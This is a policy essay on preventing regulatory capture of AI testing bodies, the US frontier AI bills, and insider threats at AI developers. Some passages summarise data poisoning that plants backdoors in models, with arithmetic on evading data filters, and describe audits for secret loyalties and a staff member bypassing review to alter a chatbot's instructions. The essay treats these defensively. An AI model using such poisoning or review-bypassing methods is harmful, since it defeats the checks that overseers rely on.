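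For the public to learn about a dangerous flaw in a model, a tester has to find the flaw and then report it plainly. Nobody has measured how often testers do either, but suppose that testers with no industry background find 40 percent of such flaws and report them all. Testers from the industry find 80 percent but play down a fifth of what they find, so the public hears of 64 percent. The industry testers would then be more useful as long as they played down less than half of their findings.

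If both groups test a model separately, the chance that at least one finds and reports a given flaw is 1 − (1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.4), or about 78 percent. The chance is lower if both groups tend to miss the same flaws or depend on the developer for information.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that capture is a matter of degree and that good design can limit it. The book calls capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if the regulation still does some good. In one chapter, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that regulators of complex industries are especially prone to capture, because they depend on companies for information and politicians cannot easily judge the regulators' work. If he is right, a rule that keeps experts out of an AI regulator could make capture more likely.

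### What $10 million buys

CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, which would therefore be around $80 million. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, CAISSI could employ 40 people and AISI 320, with nothing left for computers.

The British and American governments pay technical staff far less than AI companies do. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, including an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. The main American federal pay scale is capped at a little under $200,000. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. CAISI's entire budget would cover fewer than seven such awards. A few very large awards probably raise that average, but the gap is large even for a typical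 engineer.

Congress could narrow the pay gap with AI companies by giving CAISI its own salary scale, as it has done for financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Public bodies can also recruit people who have already made their money and want to do something else, but these recruits are likely to own a lot of shares in the companies they would test.

### Selling shares without a large tax bill

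Suppose a former OpenAI engineer owns $2 million of its shares, for which she paid almost nothing. Unless she got a waiver, the conflict-of-interest law would stop her from testing OpenAI's models for the government while she kept the shares. If she sold them, she could owe federal tax of up to 23.8 percent of her gain, or about $476,000, which is more than two years' pay at the top of the main federal pay scale.

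With a certificate of divestiture, she could postpone this tax by putting the proceeds into US government bonds or approved diversified funds within 60 days. She would pay it when she sold those investments. This makes removing the conflict cheaper for her, and the government loses little beyond the delay in collecting the tax.

Special government employees cannot get the certificate, although they include many of the part-time experts a testing body might want. Other experts may be unable to sell their shares, because employees of a private company can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. A developer could therefore make it hard for a former employee to become its tester. Selling shares also doesn't remove the hope of a future job, which seems to have influenced patent examiners.

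Some proposals would go further and exclude people because of where they have worked. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* describes a model bill for a new AI agency whose senior staff could not own AI-related shares or have recently worked at a frontier developer. Excluding recent employees would protect against lingering loyalty to a former employer, but it would also rule out many of the people with relevant expertise.

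A public body could apply such a bar to its director, who is hard to spare from any major test, and use recusal for everyone else. If there are four major developers, a tester who is recused from testing her former employer can still work on the other three. The body should also watch for bias against a former employer's competitors, since a former Anthropic employee might be too harsh on OpenAI.

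### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to let the president dismiss the heads of some agencies only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

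On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's dismissal of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve official. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow because the Court objected that the administration had not let her argue her case. An AI regulator could not count on similar treatment. In 2025 the Court had described the Federal Reserve as a uniquely structured institution with its own historical tradition, and a new office in the Commerce Department would have no such structure or tradition.

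The decision also weakens the idea of governing AI through a bipartisan commission. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that only Republicans remain at the FTC after Trump dismissed its two Democrats. A law can limit how many commissioners come from one party, but the president can leave the other seats empty.

Congress might still be able to protect officials below the head of an agency from being fired at will. The Supreme Court upheld such protection for an independent prosecutor in 1988, but it would be unwise to rely on that case when drafting an AI bill now. Ordinary testers have civil service protection, though it is weaker for those the government moves into the new Schedule Policy/Career category.

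A fixed term would therefore make dismissing the director more embarrassing but not illegal. Congress could also require the president to explain the dismissal in advance, but presidents may ignore that requirement. The law already required the president to give 30 days' notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without that notice. A federal judge later found this unlawful but did not give them their jobs back.

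### Publishing results and informing Congress

Since American law can no longer do much to protect the head of a testing body, it matters more that outsiders can see the body's findings. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars with dummies inside and share the data with the public. A manufacturer that lobbied for a more favorable assessment would have to account for the published results.

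A similar rule for AI could require publishing a summary within, say, 30 days of every test, with a list of what the testers left out and why. This would make it harder for an official to hide a finding. It would not stop someone from softening the report before publication, so testers should also be able to attach a dissent.

Congress could also receive the original reports directly, in closed session if they contained dangerous details. It already requires something similar of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which must send its budget requests to Congress and the president at the same time. The White House can still disagree with the commission, but it cannot secretly change the requests. *Slaughter* puts the commissioners' protection from dismissal in doubt, but the case did not concern duties to inform Congress.

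Legislators may leak a report, misunderstand it, or own shares in the company it criticises. Sending the report to the leading members of both parties on several committees would at least prevent any one person from suppressing it.

### Two regulators for one company

A second regulator can reveal differences in how strictly banks are rated. In the United States, federal and state regulators use the same rating system and take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so neither can choose the worst banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal regulators lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state regulators did.

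"Inconsistent Regulators: Evidence from Banking" found no sign that the revolving door explained why state bank regulators were more lenient than federal ones. Their leniency seemed to reflect concern for the local economy and, to some extent, having fewer resources. An AI testing body could be too lenient for the same two reasons, even if none of its staff ever wanted an industry job.

CAISI and AISI could systematically compare their results on the models they both test. American states could provide another check, since the president cannot dismiss a state official. But states have few people who can test a frontier model. Overlapping oversight also takes up companies' time, and each regulator may relax because it expects another to catch any problem.

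### Money with conditions attached

Industry fees would give a regulator extra money that doesn't depend on yearly votes in Congress, but companies may get something in return. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which has committed to deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline had serious safety problems more often than other drugs. If AI companies paid for tests in exchange for a deadline, testers might feel the same pressure to finish on time.

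Congress could reduce this risk by charging every large developer a fee that is set by law and doesn't depend on test results, and by fixing the regulator's budget for several years. This would protect the regulator from the companies and from an annoyed committee chair, but not necessarily from its own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of through yearly votes in Congress, but in February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

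### The three bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills differ on who would test the models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
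|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Standards for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval needed before release | Models must meet government standards |

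A regulator inside the Commerce Department would be under the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss. The original July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the job to an Under Secretary for AI Security. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, although the president normally appoints under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical forum post, points out that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions, even though the under secretary would write most of the rules.

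A captured Under Secretary would find it especially useful to be able to exempt a company by raising the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring companies under the act. The section on updating thresholds gives no power to lower them, so a stricter official could not use it to add a company that Congress had missed. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds every two years and publish the reasons, which would make an exemption easier to notice.

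### Who pays the private verifiers

The conflict-of-interest law for federal officials does not cover the staff of a private verification organisation, so a bill that relies on private verifiers has to supply its own rules. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has several:

- A verifier would need a federal licence and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry.
- It would report where its money came from and audit its own staff and leaders for independence.
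- It would lose the licence if a change in its circumstances compromised that independence.
- It would also lose the licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The last rule gives verifiers a reason to be strict, because they could lose their business over a company they had pleased. It works less well against secret flaws, which may take years to cause visible harm, if they ever do. Asking verifiers to audit their own staff is also a weak safeguard.

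The act would separately require large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, but the developer would choose the auditor and could pay for the work, so an auditor that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has promoted a similar arrangement in a draft bill that would let developers pay evaluators as long as the pay did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

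An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

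The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. Repeating a pollution measurement is also easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer. Even so, the experiment is good evidence for letting a public body assign and pay the verifiers. The White House currently lets companies choose their own. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

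### Government evaluators inside companies

Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would work for the government, so the federal conflict-of-interest law would apply to them. They would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. The announcement of the bill's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), quotes Jacobs as saying that no industry "gets to police itself", but it doesn't explain how the evaluators would stay independent of the people they worked beside every day. The bill's sponsors were still asking for comments, so they could add rules for this.

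In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also calls for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Other industries have long had such monitors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every working nuclear power plant but generally moves them within seven years so they don't become too attached to it. Federal law bars senior bank examiners from taking a job at a bank they were recently responsible for until a year after they leave government.

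An AI regulator would probably need to move evaluators between companies more often than every seven years, since companies and models change quickly. But moving them too often would waste what they had learned about each company's systems. Pairing a new evaluator with an experienced one would preserve some of this knowledge and give each of them a colleague to challenge their judgment.

Banning staff from joining a company they had evaluated for one year would address the risk that hope of a job there sways their evaluations more directly than the general federal rules do. It might also discourage good applicants. The government could pay people during that year, but at $200,000 each, ten departures a year would cost $2 million, a fifth of CAISI's current budget.

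### Is a powerful regulator a better prize?

A company, a rival or a president has more to gain from controlling a regulator that can block a model than one that can only write reports. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could even limit how fast developers' capabilities grow. Anyone who controlled that decision could protect the leading company by holding back its competitors, or punish a developer that had criticised the president. A post with that power could attract the people whom safeguards are meant to keep out.

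One reply is that officials already have much of this power, under fewer rules, as the export letter to Anthropic and the Pentagon's designation of the company showed. LawAI, an AI law research institute, argues that even if the export decision was justified, the government used improvised and possibly unlawful powers and gave the company no due process. It wants Congress to replace those powers with legislation. This argument for clear procedures is persuasive, but a new law would reduce the danger only if officials used it instead of their old powers.

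Supporters of regulation also reply that a weak regulator leaves the decisions to the companies. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause urged senators to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. A regulator that is "weakly captured," in Carpenter and Moss's terms, could still be better than none, but one that a president used to punish opponents might not be.

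Congress could make the post less valuable to capture by limiting when its holder can act. Anthropic's draft would allow the government to block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. But Anthropic benefits from a narrow power, and such a high threshold could make officials wait until it is too late to prevent the harm. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so a captured regulator could not excuse a company from paying for the harm.

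Dividing the power would also help. For example, one official could delay a release for 30 days, but a court or another agency would have to agree to anything longer. A company that captured this official could not block its competitors permanently. It might still profit from delaying a competitor by a month, so the official should also have to give written reasons that a court can check.

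## What protects an AI developer from misuse of power by its own people?

AI developers are better protected against their engineers than against their leaders, because the leaders run most of the protections. A company can make engineers get a colleague's approval before they change a model, but its chief executive may be able to change that rule. The checks that work on a chief executive are mostly controlled by others, such as a court, an outside auditor or a body that appoints the directors.

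### What directors owe the company

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director may vote for the company to buy from a firm she partly owns, but she needs to disclose her stake and let directors without a stake approve the deal. Shareholders can sue her if she hides her stake.

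Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these interests protects directors who vote for a costly delay, but the public can't use it to force one, because only shareholders can sue over the balance. In a listed company, those shareholders must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

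Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, so it must now report any transaction above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. Companies usually learn of such interests from questionnaires that directors fill out, so a director who lies may go undetected. OpenAI's board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for staff in March 2024, after the review of Sam Altman's dismissal.

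### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The seven co-founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1 percent of that vote, so they can fill those three seats whatever the other shareholders want.

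Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Since then the trustees have picked their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and Anthropic says they hold no equity and take no share of its profits. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four current trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and one empty seat. Paul Christiano, an original trustee, left in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. If he had stayed on as a trustee while working there, the institute would have had one of Anthropic's overseers testing its models.

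A hostile investor cannot buy control of Anthropic. An outsider would need the cooperation of three trustees to choose most of the board, and of a majority of the founders to control the general vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote follows the public shareholders' vote. That share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought the chief executive was abusing his position, they would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with others who would.

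An empty board seat can make this harder. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that in early October 2026, before the share sale, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. The other three directors could therefore tie a vote against the trust's appointees, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties.

It is less clear who can overrule the trust. When Anthropic set up the trust, it said that because the design was experimental, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops could not find this mechanism in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other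 than the founders receive a special class of share that votes only on limited matters.

A power to overrule the trust is useful if a foreign state or a rival wins over three trustees, who could otherwise keep choosing like-minded successors indefinitely. But it also lets the founders get around the trust if they can persuade their employees. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with a dismissed chief executive within days, so employees may do little to stop a popular leader.

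### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls who sits on the company's board, although it owned only about 26 percent of the company after the October 2025 restructuring. This control comes from a special class of shares, so it does not shrink when the company sells more stock.

The overlap between the two boards weakens this check. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring. The chair of the safety committee cannot sit on the company's board, and Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who are not on that board. The attorneys general can enforce these conditions, and OpenAI's executives cannot dismiss them. The conditions may not be permanent, though. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general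 to modify the agreement to make its share sale easier.

### Google, Meta and xAI

No trust or foundation oversees the leaders of Google, Meta or xAI. Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the shareholder votes. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Mark Zuckerberg holds around 60 percent of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024.

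Page, Brin and Zuckerberg keep control with shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If they own a fraction *x* of all the shares, and all of theirs are the ten-vote kind, they have a majority when

10*x* > 1 − *x*

That is true whenever *x* is more than one eleventh, or about 9 percent, so the other shareholders could own 90 percent of the company and still lose every vote.

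A company controlled by its founder is very hard to infiltrate from the top, because the founder can remove any director who serves a hidden interest. But nobody inside the company can remove the founder. Directors still owe legal duties to the company and can resign in protest, which would at least alert the public to a problem.

### Reviewing foreign investors

Governments screen some of the investors who might ask for a board seat. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment can review even small stakes if they are not purely passive. Most filings are voluntary, but a state-controlled investor must file before buying 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive technology company, and can be fined up to the value of the deal if it doesn't. The committee can also investigate unreported deals years after they close.

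Britain requires investors to notify the government before they acquire more than 25 percent of a company in a sensitive field such as AI, and ministers can also examine smaller stakes that bring material influence. In the European Union, each member state decides whether to block an investment.

These laws have two gaps. A foreign state can invest in AI companies through an American-run fund, and the committee usually has nothing to review if the state has no say in the fund's decisions. The laws also don't cover hiring. A state fund that wanted to appoint a director would face months of questions, but the same state could ask an engineer to apply for a job without the committee finding out.

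Anthropic's share sale has made passive ownership easier, since a foreign investor can now buy its shares on an exchange, but this brings little influence. All the voting shares on sale together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote, and Zinner notes that business partners such as Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. The partners' contracts matter more, because they set the conditions on which Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses a rent payment. There is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

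### Checking people and limiting their access

A background check can reveal a false CV, a criminal record or an undisclosed second job, but it is little help in predicting whom someone will work for later. Linwei Ding, for example, had worked at Google for three years before he began stealing from the company. American employers need an applicant's written consent for a check by an outside firm, and they cannot see the intelligence files that a government consults for a security clearance.

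This is why RAND puts more weight on what employees can do once they are inside. At its third security level, SL3, a company gives fewer people access to the weights, reviews sensitive actions both by hand and automatically, and hires outside teams to test whether a dishonest employee could succeed. It also runs an insider threat programme to watch for warning signs, such as unusual downloads, and to follow up colleagues' concerns. SL4 adds a more advanced insider threat programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and hardware that protects the logs from being altered.

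RAND's levels cover only theft, but Banerjee and Aarne apply similar measures to tampering. They recommend requiring more than one person's approval before anyone releases a model, edits a training dataset or updates the software that filters the data. A log should record who approved a release, what tests the model had passed and how it was meant to behave. The company should keep these records in storage that nobody can overwrite.

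A company can also compute a digital fingerprint of an approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Comparing it with the fingerprint of the model that customers are using would reveal a swap. This works much less well during training, because the weights, and therefore the fingerprint, change constantly. Saving a full record of every step would take an enormous amount of storage.

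Controls on data matter because even a small amount of bad data can do harm. Anthropic researchers found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9 percent of such material, an attacker would need about 287 million tokens of it to get the same amount through. Those 287 million tokens would be less than 0.0003 percent of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. An engineer who can add data after the filter has run bypasses it, so requiring a colleague to approve such additions may protect the model better than a more accurate filter would.

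### Why two people are safer than one

Sella Nevo's example of 50 employees, each with a 2 percent chance of being dishonest, shows how much a second approval helps. If the employees are independent of one another, the chance that a group of *n* contains at least two dishonest people is

1 − 0.98ⁿ − *n* × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

| People with access | Chance that at least one is dishonest | Chance that at least two are |
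|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 | 18 percent | 1.6 percent |

Reducing access and requiring two people therefore work much better together than either does alone. Two dishonest people would also have to find each other. If the company chose the approver at random, a dishonest engineer would have only a 2 percent chance of getting a dishonest one. This assumes that one employee's dishonesty is unrelated to another's, but a state that has placed one agent may have placed a second.

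On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation and had circumvented the required review. It promised checks to stop employees from doing this again and began publishing the instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was so clumsy, and a subtler one might have lasted much longer.

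A second approval is also a weaker safeguard if an AI agent gives it, because copies of the same model are not independent checks on each other. For the most sensitive changes, at least one approver should be a person who does not report to whoever requested the change.

### What developers say they do

Developers describe many of these measures publicly, in varying detail. OpenAI's governance framework covers several of them, and Anthropic has required two people to authorise access to its model weights since 2025. Google's safety framework has used RAND's security levels to describe how secure a dangerous model should be.

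Outsiders can learn from these descriptions that a control exists, but not how often staff get an exception. The result of a test in which an outside team played a dishonest employee and tried to alter a model would be better evidence. A company could publish how far the team got without revealing its methods.

### Discrimination against foreign staff

Security measures aimed at staff can easily turn into suspicion of foreigners. Foreign governments sometimes press their citizens abroad for help, and may threaten their relatives at home. But AI developers depend heavily on immigrants. MacroPolo, a research group, found that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States.

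American law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin and restricts discrimination by citizenship, with exceptions when another law or a government contract requires it. Sharing restricted technology with a foreign employee can count as exporting it, so an employer may need an export licence for that employee. But the employer may not use export controls as an excuse to refuse foreign applicants in general. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that it had discriminated while trying to comply with export rules.

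Nationality is also a poor way to find agents. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, of acting for Saudi Arabia while he worked at Twitter. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage, but several of its cases against academics failed. The department ended the initiative in 2022, partly because it had created a perception of bias.

Applying the same rules to everyone in a sensitive post is fairer and probably safer. A company can ask them about outside employers, foreign funding and attempts to pressure them. It can also promise to help anyone who reports a threat to their family. An employee has a strong reason to keep quiet about contact from an intelligence service if she expects to lose her job for admitting it.

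### Slower research

Every approval takes time, and strict limits on access stop researchers from trying ideas or seeing one another's results. Safety researchers may suffer most, since many of them need to experiment on the strongest models. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Banerjee and Aarne accept that their proposals would slow work. They add that splitting knowledge of the data filters between teams can concentrate power in the few people who still see the whole system.

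The time spent on approvals depends on how many actions need them. If 1,000 engineers each make ten changes a day and a colleague spends five minutes checking each change, the checks take more than 800 hours a day. If only the 20 changes that affect the weights, the scoring rules or the final training data need checking, the checks take less than two hours. The copy-resistant software that RAND recommends would also let a company keep access fairly broad. A developer in a close race may still skip some of these safeguards unless its competitors have to adopt them too.

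### Employees who report their leaders

A chief executive who misuses power usually needs help from employees, so employees are the people most likely to know about it. Some have had a financial reason to stay silent. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

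Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers at frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must share its reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer accused in them.

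The act leaves out most engineers, who must rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking. It also focuses on disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A plan to make a model quietly favour the chief executive might not be covered, unless it also broke the company's published safety framework or led the company to mislead the public about such risks.

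The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would go further, covering contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Whistleblowers who lost their jobs could seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company listed its shares, because federal law already protects staff of public companies who report securities fraud, which could include a false statement to investors about safety.

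Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower law has protected people who report violations of the EU's AI Act. It also covers contractors and job applicants, and an employer who punishes a whistleblower must prove that it had another reason. The European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. An engineer in San Francisco could send the office evidence, but EU law would be little help if she lost her job, because American law governs her employment.

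### Audits, model rules and outside access

Whistleblowers can report only what they see. If AI does most of the work, a leader could tamper with a model without telling anyone, so some of the evidence has to come from the models.

Forethought recommends that developers audit models for secret loyalties by examining the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Banerjee and Aarne want these audits throughout development, because auditors can then compare each saved version with the one before. They think auditors need access to the weights, because questioning a model from outside is inadequate for finding backdoors. An auditor is a weak check on a chief executive who hires and can dismiss them. An auditor who works only from a copy the company supplies also cannot be sure that customers use the same model.

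Published rules for a model's behaviour also help. Forethought wants them to require models to obey the law and refuse to help anyone evade security or plant a secret loyalty in a model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids it to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such attempts have historically needed. OpenAI's rules commit the company not to let its models undermine people's autonomy or participation in civic life.

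A model may not follow its published rules, and the company that writes them can change them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not some that it trains for specialised purposes, and a leader who wanted an obedient assistant could ask for one of those. Publishing the rules still makes abuse riskier. If an engineer finds that a model favours the chief executive, a public rule gives her a violation she can easily explain to a regulator, rather than just odd behaviour.

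The third proposal is to share access. Forethought argues that several independent groups should be able to use a developer's strongest systems, so that a small circle cannot plan with AI that nobody else can match. It also wants companies to report how they use their computing power, since a secret training run would need a lot of it. Sharing access conflicts with staff security, because every extra user is another person who might be bribed or hacked. Letting outsiders use the model through a monitored connection, without access to the weights, would remove much of the risk of theft but not the risk that they misuse the model.

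### An engineer, a director and a chief executive

Suppose an engineer takes instructions from a foreign intelligence service, a director secretly owns part of a competitor, and a chief executive wants the next model to serve him personally.

| Safeguard | Engineer | Director | Chief executive | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | Strong | None | Weak | Executives |
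| Protected logs | Strong if someone reads them | None | Some | Executives, unless an outsider keeps a copy |
| Disclosure of interests | Weak | Strong if she tells the truth | Some | Anyone willing to lie |
| Power to replace directors | None | Strong | Some | At Anthropic, probably founders and employees together; at Meta, Zuckerberg already holds it |
| Whistleblower law | Some | Weak | Strong if someone knows | Legislators |
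| Outside audits of models | Some | None | Some | Executives, unless a law or contract requires them |
| Published model rules | Some | None | Some | Executives |

The engineer faces the most obstacles and cannot turn any of them off. Her best chance is to make a harmful change look like an ordinary mistake that a busy colleague will approve. If she works on the security team, she may be able to alter the monitoring, so changes to its settings should also need a second person's approval.

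None of the technical measures would affect the director, because she never works directly with a model. She could sound prudent while arguing for a delay that helps the competitor. Her colleagues would probably learn of the stake from outside the company, through a tax record, a former spouse or a journalist. Until then, their best protection is that she has only one vote. A board could reduce the danger by asking directors to let an outside firm check their financial statements, as some financial regulators do with their own staff.

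The chief executive can weaken most of the company's own safeguards and give a plausible reason each time, such as that approvals slow the company down, logs contain trade secrets, or auditors might leak. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it proposes, but points out that one person could not remove government oversight or contract terms that are enforced technically. It also suggests that many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even imperfect obstacles could prevent an attempt.

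Obstacles to misuse are easiest to put in place before anyone needs them. A board could decide now that nobody may suspend logging, audits or two-person approval on a frontier model without the board's consent, and that the security team must report any attempt directly to the independent directors. An honest chief executive would lose little by agreeing, and a later one would have to explain any request to repeal the rule.
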